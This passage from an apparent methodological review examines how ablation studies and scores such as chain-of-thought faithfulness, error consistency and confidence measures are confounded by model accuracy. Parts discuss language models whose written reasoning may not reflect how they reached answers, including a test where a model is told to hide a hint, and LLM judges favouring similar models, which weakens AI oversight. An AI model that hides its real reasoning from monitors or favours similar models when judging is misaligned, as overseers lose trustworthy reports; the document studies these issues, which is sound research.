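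A removal can also be too small. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) applied INLP to a task designed so that the right answer depends on two features. The model had to judge whether a sentence still follows after someone replaces a phrase in it with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. The two features are how the phrases are related and whether the context, such as a negation, reverses the inference. One model was 79.8% accurate, and removing either feature or both changed this by at most 0.3 points. Removing the right answer itself, treated as a feature, lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points in this model, but by 16.5 in another.

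Removing random dimensions did not reduce accuracy either, so the first control could not reveal the problem. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too few of the many dimensions. Alternatively, later non-linear steps might still have been able to use information that a linear probe missed. Either way, unchanged accuracy after ablation is weak evidence that a model does not use a feature.

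Researchers can also check the edit itself before looking at the model's answers. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained separate probes to measure an edit's completeness (how fully it changes the target feature) and its selectivity (how little it changes other features). They found a trade-off between the two in BERT, and methods that remove a feature were far less reliable than methods that give it a different value. Their selectivity score covered only one other feature, so it would have missed damage elsewhere.

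### The same damage on different scales

Suppose the edit is perfect and lowers the log-odds of the right answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 1 in each of three models. The apparent size of the effect depends on each model's initial *p*.

| Probability before | Probability after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94.7% | 3.3 points | 0.03 | 1 |
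| 60% | 35.6% | 24.4 points | 0.52 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6 points | 0.99 | 1 |

In terms of probability, the second model seems to depend on the feature seven times as much as the first. Accuracy can exaggerate the difference further because it reflects only whether the right answer is the most probable one. If there are two possible answers and each model's probability for the right one is the same on every question, the first model, near its ceiling, stays at 100% accuracy, the second falls from 100% to 0%, and the third, already at its floor, stays at 0%.

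Log-probability still falls with damage when the probability of the right answer is near zero, but it barely changes when that probability is near one. Log-odds remain sensitive at both extremes. When there are more than two possible answers, many researchers instead use the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

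The logit difference is usually the best of these measures for comparing models of different ability, but it depends on the scale of a model's raw scores and ignores every answer except the chosen two. If one model's raw scores are all twice as large as another's, its logit difference will fall twice as far, even if the ablation doesn't change its top answers.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found a case in which ablation greatly reduced the logit difference but barely changed accuracy. Xu ablated attention heads, which move information between words, in three models with about a billion active parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In OLMoE, ablating five heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 59%, but the logit difference between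 the two names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. This means the right name went from roughly 52 times as likely as the wrong one to 2.6 times as likely.

OLMoE's accuracy is also a poor measure of its ability here. The unaltered model preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.6% of the prompts, but on about 41% of them some other word scored higher than both names. Pythia 1B had an accuracy of 90.4% but was no better at choosing between the names.

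### One attention head at a time

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating, or switching off, single attention heads in GPT-2 small and found that it did so incorrectly. Each layer of the model runs 12 heads in parallel, joins their outputs, and multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. The program set a head-sized slice to zero after the mixing, which removes a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects of this ablation were almost uncorrelated with those of the corrected version (*r* = 0.057). The two versions' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

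Huang then looked for heads that matter for copying. The model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to produce the fourth. To see whether the heads were specific to copying, Huang also tested them on adding two numbers. GPT-2 small was 99.5% accurate at copying and 0.0% accurate at addition. Ablation can't lower an accuracy of 0.0%, so any head whose ablation hurt copying would have looked specific to it. Huang therefore used log-probability instead of accuracy.

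Huang used half of the 200 copying examples to pick the five heads whose removal did the most harm, and the other half to test them. On the test half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). The average drop was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 nats for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of these sets reached 0.412. Each figure is an average over heads removed one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of removing all five together.

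The evidence that the heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats. The gap between the tasks was 0.139 nats, and 7.8% of random sets of heads had a gap at least as large. When Huang repeated the test with 500 examples, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so they may do general processing that both tasks need. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test (*p* = 0.001).

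Measuring damage in log-probability may understate how specific the heads are to copying in GPT-2 small. The average log-probabilities correspond to a probability of about 44% for the right word in copying and 0.06% for the right sum in addition. From those starting points, lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces log-probability by about 0.68 nats in copying and 1.00 nats in addition. The same drop in log-odds therefore looks like more damage on addition.

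### How far apart are targeted and random damage?

Ablating selected components sometimes lowers accuracy far more than a control ablation does. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in an answer over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. On Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, ablating the highest-ranked components in layers 2 to 8 lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%. A control ablation of the same size lowered it to 89.4%.

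The 54-point gap is hard to explain as the harm that any ablation of this size would do, but it could partly reflect the fragility of early layers. The controls were random dimensions or components from later layers, and Kong and colleagues report no control confined to layers 2 to 8. Such a control matters because Xu found that removing random heads from early layers of OLMo 1B lowered accuracy at continuing sequences such as days of the week by 57.5 points on average, compared with 81 points for chosen heads in the same layers. The Countdown result may also apply only to easier items, because the two diffusion models solved just 48% and 32% of the full set.

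Xu's controls also show that a single random draw can be misleading. For the five OLMoE heads that attend to the repeated name, one random control set of heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Over ten random sets, the average drop was 10.6 points, with a standard deviation of 13.5.

The gap is much narrower in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, by Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025). For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, including several kinds of agreement, they found the units in seven models that respond most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated those units and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

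| Share of units | Replacement value | Chosen units | Random units | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

Random ablation does about three-quarters as much harm as targeted ablation when units are replaced with the mean, but less than a quarter as much when they are set to zero. Targeted ablation does nearly the same harm in both cases. The mean is a single value taken over all units, and it was almost zero in five of the seven models, so mean and zero replacement hardly differed there. The extra harm from random ablation with the mean therefore probably comes from the other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma.

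Setting 1% of the units to zero lowered DeepSeek's score by 0.76 points and Gemma's by 20.91. Gemma may be more sensitive to ablation in general, so the larger drop doesn't show that it uses these units more. Comparing the models also requires the result of ablating randomly chosen units in each one.

Even a random ablation of the same size can be a misleading baseline. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In a small Qwen3.5 model, perplexity was between 6.5 and 66 times as high after removing random layers as after removing the same number of layers of one type. The 66-fold figure varied widely between random draws, some of which removed critical early layers.

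Ablating more and more units doesn't distinguish removing a feature from damaging the model. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), language scores fell steadily as researchers damaged more of the units they had linked to a language disorder, but they also fell steadily, though less, when the researchers damaged increasing numbers of randomly chosen units.

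*Computational Lesions* proposes matching random and targeted ablations by the general damage they do instead of the number of parts they remove. A researcher would choose a random ablation that raises perplexity as much as the targeted one, then compare how much each harms performance on the task. This test is stricter but, like matching on accuracy, it can hide a real effect if the model also uses the feature to predict ordinary text.

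### Other tasks and ordinary text

Another way to detect general damage is to see what else the ablation harms. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for the circuits of six tasks in five models. For most of the tasks, ablating the task's own circuit did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, so by the usual standard these circuits matter.

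They then ablated the circuits of the other tasks. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the other main part of each layer), ablating a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more harm than ablating another task's, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits. These circuits had many components in common. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were far more task-specific, with corresponding gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points.

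Li and Subramani's design has an advantage over Huang's because it keeps the task fixed and changes the circuit. Huang removed the same heads and compared two tasks, so a difference could arise because one task is more fragile or because the scale affects the two tasks differently. A floor effect can still hide a difference in Li and Subramani's design, since two ablations that both destroy performance on the task will look equally harmful.

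A model can use components that aren't specific to one task. For example, it may compare numbers in the same way when it reads prices and when it reads dates, so removing that ability should harm both tasks. The small gaps show that these circuits do little to explain what distinguishes one task from another, but the ablations may still have removed something the model uses.

Hardy and Padó (2026) set a stricter standard in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, where they looked for internal features that detect grammatical errors. They used three tests of whether ablating such a detector makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, leaves the probability of grammatical ones almost unchanged, and affects the ungrammatical ones more. Depending on the model, 6 to 13 of the 13 grammatical phenomena clearly passed the first test. One phenomenon passed all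 three tests in the same layer of GPT-2, and none did in the other five models. The second test allows an average change of less than 0.05 nats for a whole sentence, so it would also reject a detector that has a minor second role.

Perplexity on ordinary text is a broader check for damage, but because it averages over many words, it can hide where the damage comes from. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied how a model's answer to one yes/no question influences its answer to the next. Ablating a single direction removed at least 85% of this influence in each of 19 instruction-tuned models, while ablating a random direction left most of it in place. In Gemma-2-27B, the ablation also multiplied perplexity by 15.4. Most of that increase came from the first token, where many models concentrate their attention. When Armstrong excluded that token from the ablation, perplexity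 rose by only 10% and the influence still disappeared.

With the first token spared, the ablation raised Qwen3-4B's perplexity by only 1.3% and did not lower its accuracy on a general knowledge test. But when Armstrong asked the model single questions, with no earlier answer to influence it, about a third of its answers switched between yes and no. Armstrong attributes this to the direction also carrying part of the model's general tendency to answer yes or no. If so, the ablation removed a second use of the same direction, which neither the random control nor the text test could have revealed.

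## Which other scores have turned out to track accuracy, and can a formula correct them?

Researchers also measure how much a model relies on things outside its activations, such as the reasoning it writes down or the picture that comes with a question. Other scores measure whether two models make the same mistakes, or whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Nearly all of these scores compare answers, so they depend on how many are right. Researchers have proposed formulas meant to remove the effect of accuracy from several of them.

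### Does written reasoning change the answer?

Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. The steps are faithful if they describe the process that actually produced the answer. Nobody can observe that directly, so Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured something easier. They asked each question with and without written reasoning and counted how often the model gave the same answer:

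*S* = (number of questions with the same answer both times) / (number of questions).

A high *S* counts as unfaithful because the model would mostly have reached the same answers without the steps, so there is little reason to trust the steps as an explanation.

On seven of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model. On six of them, it also changed its answer more often than any smaller model, probably because the smaller models gained little or nothing from reasoning. On addition problems, *S* rose with model size and was higher for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a large model may already be confident of the answer, so the reasoning doesn't change it. They advise choosing a less capable model where faithful reasoning matters.

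The pattern also has a purely arithmetical cause. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly both with and without reasoning must give the same answer both times. If its accuracy is *a*₀ without reasoning and *a*₁ with it, *S* must therefore be at least *a*₀ + *a*₁ − 1. The 175-billion-parameter model was 96% accurate both ways on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so its answer could change on at most 8% of them. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, its accuracies of 28% without reasoning and 43% with it were too low to impose such a limit.

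A related test cuts the reasoning off early and gives a higher score the more often this changes the answer. The score was 0.44 on AQuA and 0.02 on ARC-Easy. Across the eight benchmarks, the score has a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy when the model answers without reasoning. The accuracy gained from reasoning predicts the score less well. The logic benchmark LogiQA had the second-highest score, although reasoning added only 1 point of accuracy there.

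The measurement is still valid as a measure of *need*, because the model really could answer most ARC-Easy questions without writing any reasoning. But a model can use reasoning that it does not need, just as a network can use a component whose loss another pathway would make up for. When Lanham and colleagues put a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there, the corresponding score was higher than in the cut-off test on all eight benchmarks (0.07 against 0.02 on ARC-Easy). Apparently, the mistake changed some answers that had stayed the same when the reasoning was cut off.

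### Always choosing the same letter

A model can also give the same answer with and without reasoning because it can't solve the problem either way. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the experiment with three families of open models. The smallest model, a 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, gave the same answer in both conditions on 99.6% of AQuA questions, although its accuracy was only 25%. It strongly favored certain letters. When the order of the options differed between the two conditions, it gave the same answer only 24.0% of the time.

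One correction for this bias is to have the model answer each question twice without reasoning, with the options shuffled in between. If *N* is the share of questions on which the model picks the same *letter* both times, the normalised score is *S*/*N*, where *S* is the original score.

Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the score before this correction (*R*² = 0.025) and most of it afterwards (*R*² = 0.74). The raw scores were high both for weak models that repeated a letter and for strong models that repeated the right answer, so a straight line fit them poorly. After the correction, the weak models no longer stood out as unfaithful.

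The formula itself probably contributes to the new correlation, because *N* falls as models learn to use the content of the options, and dividing by a smaller *N* raises the scores of capable models. A model that always chooses A has *S* = 1 and *N* = 1, so its normalised score is 1. A model that is 90% accurate and answers based on the content of the options picks the same letter after a shuffle only when its preferred option lands in the same place. With four options, this happens about a quarter of the time, so *N* is about 0.25. If *S* is 0.9, the normalised score is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6.

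Bentham and colleagues also tried shuffling the options between the two conditions, which needs no division. The resulting score correlated even more strongly with accuracy (*R*² = 0.862), and for capable models the two were almost equal. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, the three Llama 2 models were 54%, 65% and 77% accurate with reasoning, and gave the same answer in both conditions 52%, 63% and 75% of the time.

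They conclude that how often answers change is a poor measure of faithfulness, because it would imply that models reason differently from their written steps whenever they are good at a task. They suggest that capable models may instead hold the information from those steps in their parameters and use it even when they write nothing. The written steps could then accurately describe a process that does not depend on writing them.

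### Newer measures of faithfulness

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that there is still no gold standard for faithfulness when the model's underlying reasoning is unknown, and treats all existing metrics as proxies. These proxies often disagree. Under one common test, reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that in some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed this test counted as faithful under other metrics. Disagreement this large means that at least some of the metrics measure something other than faithfulness, possibly accuracy.

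One newer measure does not compare answers at all. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, have a capable language model mark which earlier steps logically support each step of the written reasoning. They then compare the probabilities that the tested model gives to each step under different amounts of context:

- *D*₁ is how much the predictions depend on earlier steps beyond the supporting ones.
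- *D*₂ is how much they depend on the supporting steps.

The unfaithfulness score is *D*₁/(*D*₁ + *D*₂), the share of the dependence that the logic of the written argument does not account for. The test prompt included the model's previous answer, a statement that an expert considered it correct, and an instruction not to mention this. With Qwen3-30B, the score for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems, from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that require combining several facts.

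The score had no consistent link with correctness. Liu and colleagues measured the link with Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, minus the chance that it scores lower. Across the three datasets, δ was −0.12, −0.12 and 0.25 for the final answer, and 0.19, 0.15 and −0.18 for the whole response.

This result is better than *S*'s, but it comes from a different kind of test. Liu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from the same model, while Bentham and colleagues measured the correlation across models and benchmarks. A score can be unrelated to correctness within each model and still be higher in more accurate models. Keeping only the reasoning that reached a correct answer would not solve this problem, because it would select different questions for each model.

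The new score also tends to rise with the model's uncertainty about its final answer (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets). More capable models are often surer of their answers, so ability could still affect the score through uncertainty.

Training results give some evidence that the unfaithfulness score can change while accuracy stays almost the same. After ordinary fine-tuning on its own correct solutions, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 78.2% on the first set of mathematics problems and an unfaithfulness score of 19.8%. Training that also rewarded faithfulness and efficiency gave an accuracy of 78.8% and a score of 18.3%, but the difference in scores is only about twice its standard error.

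### Dividing by accuracy

The simplest correction divides a score by the model's accuracy. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, did this for models that answer questions about pictures. To measure how much a model relies on the picture, they gave each question a picture from another question and recorded the loss of accuracy:

*P* = (*A* − *A*ₛ) / *Z*,

where *A* is ordinary accuracy, *A*ₛ is accuracy with shuffled pictures, and *Z* is a normalising factor. For comparisons between models on one task, they set *Z* = *A*. They give a clear reason for this. If shuffling reduces two models to the same level of guessing, the model that was better to begin with loses more, so the raw loss mixes reliance on the picture with ability.

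The first four columns below come from their results for a large set of picture questions. The last column instead divides the loss by (*A* − 31.4%), where 31.4% is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. This is the same kind of rescaling as for interchange intervention accuracy.

| Model | *A* (%) | *A*ₛ (%) | Loss (points) | Loss / *A* (%) | Loss / (*A* − 31.4) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
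| LXMERT | 69.0 | 36.5 | 32.5 | 47.2 | 87 |
| BAN | 65.7 | 35.1 | 30.6 | 46.6 | 89 |
| BUTD | 63.1 | 34.4 | 28.7 | 45.5 | 91 |
| LMH | 54.3 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 48.6 | 115 |

The raw loss ranks the models in order of accuracy. Dividing by accuracy moves LMH from last place to first, which is plausible because its designers built it to rely less on the wording of the question. The other three models keep their order. Subtracting the floor before dividing reverses the raw order. All three columns use the same measurements, so the ranking depends on which correction seems right.

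Dividing by accuracy fails because guessing keeps *A*ₛ above zero. Suppose two models rely completely on the picture and both fall to 30% when the pictures are wrong. If one starts at 50% and the other at 90%, their scores are 20/50 = 40% and 60/90 = 67%, even though the formula was meant to remove differences caused by accuracy.

The floor also distorts comparisons between types of question. LXMERT scores 24% on yes/no questions and 72% on questions that are neither yes/no nor about numbers. Always giving the most common answer is right 49% of the time on the yes/no questions and 3% of the time on the others. Subtracting those floors from accuracy changes the scores to 58% and 77%, a much smaller gap.

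The most common answer is also an imperfect floor, because a model given the wrong picture can still often guess the answer from the question. A model trained without pictures would provide a better floor, but it could match or exceed the full model's accuracy, which would make the denominator zero or negative. Gat and colleagues found such a case in a benchmark of questions about videos of social situations. A classifier given only the proposed answers was right 68.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the benchmark's original model, which also had the question and the video.

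### Subtracting the agreement that accuracy predicts

Another approach works out how often two models would agree by chance, given their accuracies, and counts only the agreement beyond that. *Error consistency* applies this to whether two models are right and wrong on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe it as follows. For accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, the expected agreement is

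*c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂),

which adds the chance that both are right to the chance that both are wrong. If *c*ₒ is the observed agreement, error consistency is

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

For two models that are both 90% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. For two at 60%, it is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Suppose each pair agrees on 88% of the questions. The first pair then has κ = 0.06/0.18 = 0.33, and the second has κ = 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. The less accurate models have much more similar patterns of errors, even though both pairs have the same raw agreement.

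Goel and colleagues wanted to fix two problems with error consistency. It treats any two wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways look as similar as possible. It also ignores probabilities. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models are nearly identical, but their top answers differ.

Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the formula for κ and changes what goes into it. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

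*c*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and *k* is the number of options. The division by *k* − 1 reflects an assumption that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

The same formula can correct the score for written reasoning by treating one model with and without reasoning as two models. The table shows this correction for the answers that Bentham and colleagues collected from Llama 2, using accuracy in place of average probability and assuming four options per question.

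| Benchmark | Parameters | Same answer (%) | Expected from accuracy (%) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 7 billion | 75.9 | 57.1 | 0.44 |
| | 13 billion | 82.9 | 70.3 | 0.42 |
| | 70 billion | 91.9 | 85.0 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7 billion | 66.6 | 39.5 | 0.45 |
| | 13 billion | 70.9 | 46.5 | 0.46 |
| | 70 billion | 76.4 | 60.6 | 0.40 |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 62.0 | 39.8 | 0.37 |
| | 13 billion | 67.2 | 45.7 | 0.40 |
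| | 70 billion | 73.8 | 57.9 | 0.38 |

The rate of repeated answers rises by 10 to 16 points from the smallest to the largest model, but κ shows no steady trend. On these benchmarks, higher accuracy alone would make the larger models' reasoning look about this much less faithful.

Removing the effect of accuracy seems reasonable if the aim is to learn how the model treats its written reasoning. But κ corrects too much if the aim is to learn how often the reasoning makes a difference. A larger model that can answer more questions correctly without its reasoning does need it less often, and the formula subtracts that real difference.

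### Can κ still depend on accuracy?

κ can still depend on accuracy, most obviously when the two models' accuracies differ. Suppose one model is 95% accurate and the other 65%. On at least 30% of the questions, one must be right and the other wrong, so their agreement can't exceed 0.70. The agreement expected by chance is 0.635, so κ can't exceed 0.065/0.365 = 0.18, even if the weaker model gets every question wrong that the better one does.

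Error consistency (κ) still depends on accuracy when two models are equally accurate. Suppose each model answers a question correctly when an internal signal exceeds some threshold, and that this signal is normally distributed across questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. With that correlation held fixed, κ is 0.33 if both models are 60% accurate, 0.25 at 90%, and 0.12 at 99%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) likewise warns that error consistency may be "overcalibrated" on accuracy.

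The formula also assumes that an independent model gets a random subset of questions right. In practice, unrelated models tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so some agreement beyond *c*ₑ comes from differences in question difficulty.

Besides using the formula, Goel and colleagues asked language models to judge other models' answers without an answer key, and found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% against 41%.

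Across all judges, the correlation between similarity and judged score averaged 0.84. Goel and colleagues expected less accurate models to have lower CAPA values with capable judges, so they also controlled for accuracy, and the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. The preference for similar models remained, but much of the original correlation was associated with accuracy, even though CAPA already includes a correction for it.

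They also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The threshold example suggests that the formula alone doesn't cause this, since in that example κ falls as accuracy rises even though the underlying similarity stays the same. The reported rise is therefore more convincing than a fall would have been, though shared difficulty could still explain part of it.

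### Dividing confidence by sensitivity

Confidence scores have a similar problem. A model's confidence is useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the two may be easier to tell apart when the task is easy for the model. Psychologists who study people's insight into their own judgements have long corrected for this with a ratio from signal detection theory.

Imagine a listener who has to say whether a recording contains a faint tone. The hit rate is how often the listener says yes when there is a tone, and the false-alarm rate is how often the listener says yes when there is none. Sensitivity is

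*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, *d*′ is about 2. Meta-*d*′ is the sensitivity that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the listener's pattern of confidence ratings. If it is 1.5, the ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′ is 0.75, meaning the confidence ratings use only part of the information behind the decisions. A second listener with *d*′ = 1 and meta-*d*′ = 0.75 has the same ratio, despite being worse at the task.

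Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, applied this ratio to language models that answered factual questions in their own words, but then dropped it. The ratio requires a choice between two alternatives, such as tone or no tone, which an open question doesn't offer. The only way to apply the formula is to treat right and wrong answers as the two kinds of trial and confidence as the response. But then *d*′ and meta-*d*′ come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. The remaining differences in the ratio mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or wrong ones, and had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a direct measure of this.

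The replacement comes from information theory:

meta-*I* = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness).

The numerator is how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. The denominator is the initial uncertainty, which is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and 0.47 bits at 90%. The ratio is 0 if confidence removes none of the uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in an answer, which avoids asking the model how sure it is.

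Among four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the measure ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.80 on those questions and 0.00 on a second dataset. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or below would occur by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence of a link.

An earlier version of the study reported a perfect inverse ranking on TriviaQA, with a correlation of −1.00. This was partly because the program that marked the answers often missed correct ones inside longer sentences, and some models wrote longer sentences than others. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli fixed this, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and the model dropped from first to third place on the information measure. Marking errors like these affect any formula that uses accuracy.

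Dividing by *H* does not guarantee independence from accuracy. If a weak confidence signal separates right from wrong answers equally well in two models, one 50% accurate and the other 90%, meta-*I* is about 23% lower in the second. This difference could not show up in Cacioli's data, because all four accuracies were between 48% and 63%, where *H* hardly changes.

### Behaviour and internal features

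The score for written reasoning, the Perceptual Score, error consistency and CAPA are computed only from a model's inputs and outputs. So are the scores in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* and Cacioli's study, which also use output probabilities. None of these scores therefore measures the use of an internal feature. They can show that an answer depends on a picture or a sentence, but not which activations carry the information. For example, two models could have the same Perceptual Score even if one recognises objects and the other only colours.

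In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues examine the model's internals more directly. They erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and measure the effect on its answer. This tests whether the model relies on knowledge that it also wrote down, the possibility that Bentham and colleagues raised. Like other ablations, this method needs controls for general damage to the model.

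*Decision variable correlation*, proposed by Qian and colleagues, compares two networks' internal representations directly. For a choice such as cat or dog, it finds the direction in each network's activations that best separates the two classes. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable. The method then correlates the two networks' decision variables across images of the same class and corrects for noise. The score does not depend on where a threshold falls, so it can reflect differences between networks that both classify every image correctly, such as which cats fall closest to the dogs.

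Qian and colleagues used it to compare 43 image classifiers with recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. The average correlation between a classifier and the monkeys was 0.29, compared with 0.57 between the monkeys. More accurate classifiers were less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity.

The researchers choose the separating direction, however, so decision variable correlation compares what is decodable in two networks, not what they use.

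### What a correction assumes

Each of these formulas makes an assumption about how a model's score would change if only its accuracy changed. Dividing by accuracy assumes that the score would rise in a straight line from zero, while rescaled interchange intervention accuracy assumes a straight line from a measured floor. κ assumes that errors fall on random questions, and meta-*d*′/*d*′ assumes that the evidence follows particular normal distributions. If the assumption is wrong, the formula leaves some of the confound in place or creates one in the opposite direction, as the two ways of rescaling the picture scores may have done.

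If better models really do use a feature more, a corrected score should still correlate with accuracy, so a remaining correlation does not show that the correction failed. Decision variable correlation, for example, is meant to be independent of accuracy, and Qian and colleagues interpret its correlation of −0.70 with accuracy as a real divergence between accurate classifiers and brains.

A more informative test changes accuracy in a way that should not affect the measured property. Cacioli raised the temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly. Accuracy fell, but the information measure barely changed in three of the four models. This is evidence that the measure doesn't simply track accuracy in those three, at least over the range of accuracies tested.

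The formulas also assume that accuracy affects the score, not the reverse. On the algebra problems in Lanham and colleagues' study, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. The model was more accurate because it relied on its reasoning, so dividing a measure of that reliance by the higher accuracy would lower the score for a gain that the reliance itself produced.

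## Should feature use be measured only on inputs the model gets right?

Researchers can compute a feature-use score only on the inputs a model gets right, instead of correcting the score with a formula. This correctness filtering is simple and often removes part of the performance confound. But it keeps different inputs for different models, which can make a weaker model appear to use a feature more than a stronger one.

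### The case for filtering

When a network answers correctly, a researcher has a known behaviour to explain and can propose an algorithm that produces it. A wrong answer may come from a failure that no simple algorithm describes.

Errors also lower the score. Model B, the invented model that ignores negation, scored only 80% for this reason. On the eighty questions it gets right, every swap produces the right new answer, so filtering out the others raises its score to 100% and removes the whole confound.

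Filtering works this well because Model B makes the same errors before and after the swap. Suppose instead that a model answers wrongly at random in 20% of its runs, whatever the question. Even if we drop the questions it got wrong before the swap, it will still get 20% of the remaining ones wrong after the swap, so the filtered score is still 80%.

Filtering out wrong answers only partly removes the effect of guessing. A model might know the answers to 40% of a set of yes/no questions and guess the rest, which gives it an accuracy of 70%. If swaps always succeed on the questions it knows and succeed half the time on the others, its score is also 70%. Filtering removes the wrong guesses but keeps the correct ones, which make up 43% of the remaining answers, so the score rises only to 79%. A second model that knows 80% of the answers scores 90% before filtering and 94% after, so filtering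 narrows the difference between the models from 20 points to 16. Filtering would work better on a task with many possible answers, where guesses are rarely correct.

### The selection gap

Let *C* be 1 if the network's original answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Let *A* be 1 if the network responds to the intervention as the hypothesis predicts and 0 if it does not. The score on all inputs is the average of *A*, written E[*A*]. The score on correct inputs is E[*AC*]/E[*C*], because *AC* is 1 only when both are 1. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the difference between the two, the selection gap:

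Δ = E[*AC*]/E[*C*] − E[*A*] = (E[*AC*] − E[*A*]E[*C*]) / E[*C*] = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1).

This is an identity, so it holds for any data. The gap is zero if the network gets everything right, or if *A* and *C* are uncorrelated. It also equals

Δ = (error rate) × (score on correct inputs − score on incorrect inputs),

which means that filtering can never change a score by more than the error rate. In a network with 98% accuracy, the choice matters by at most 2 points.

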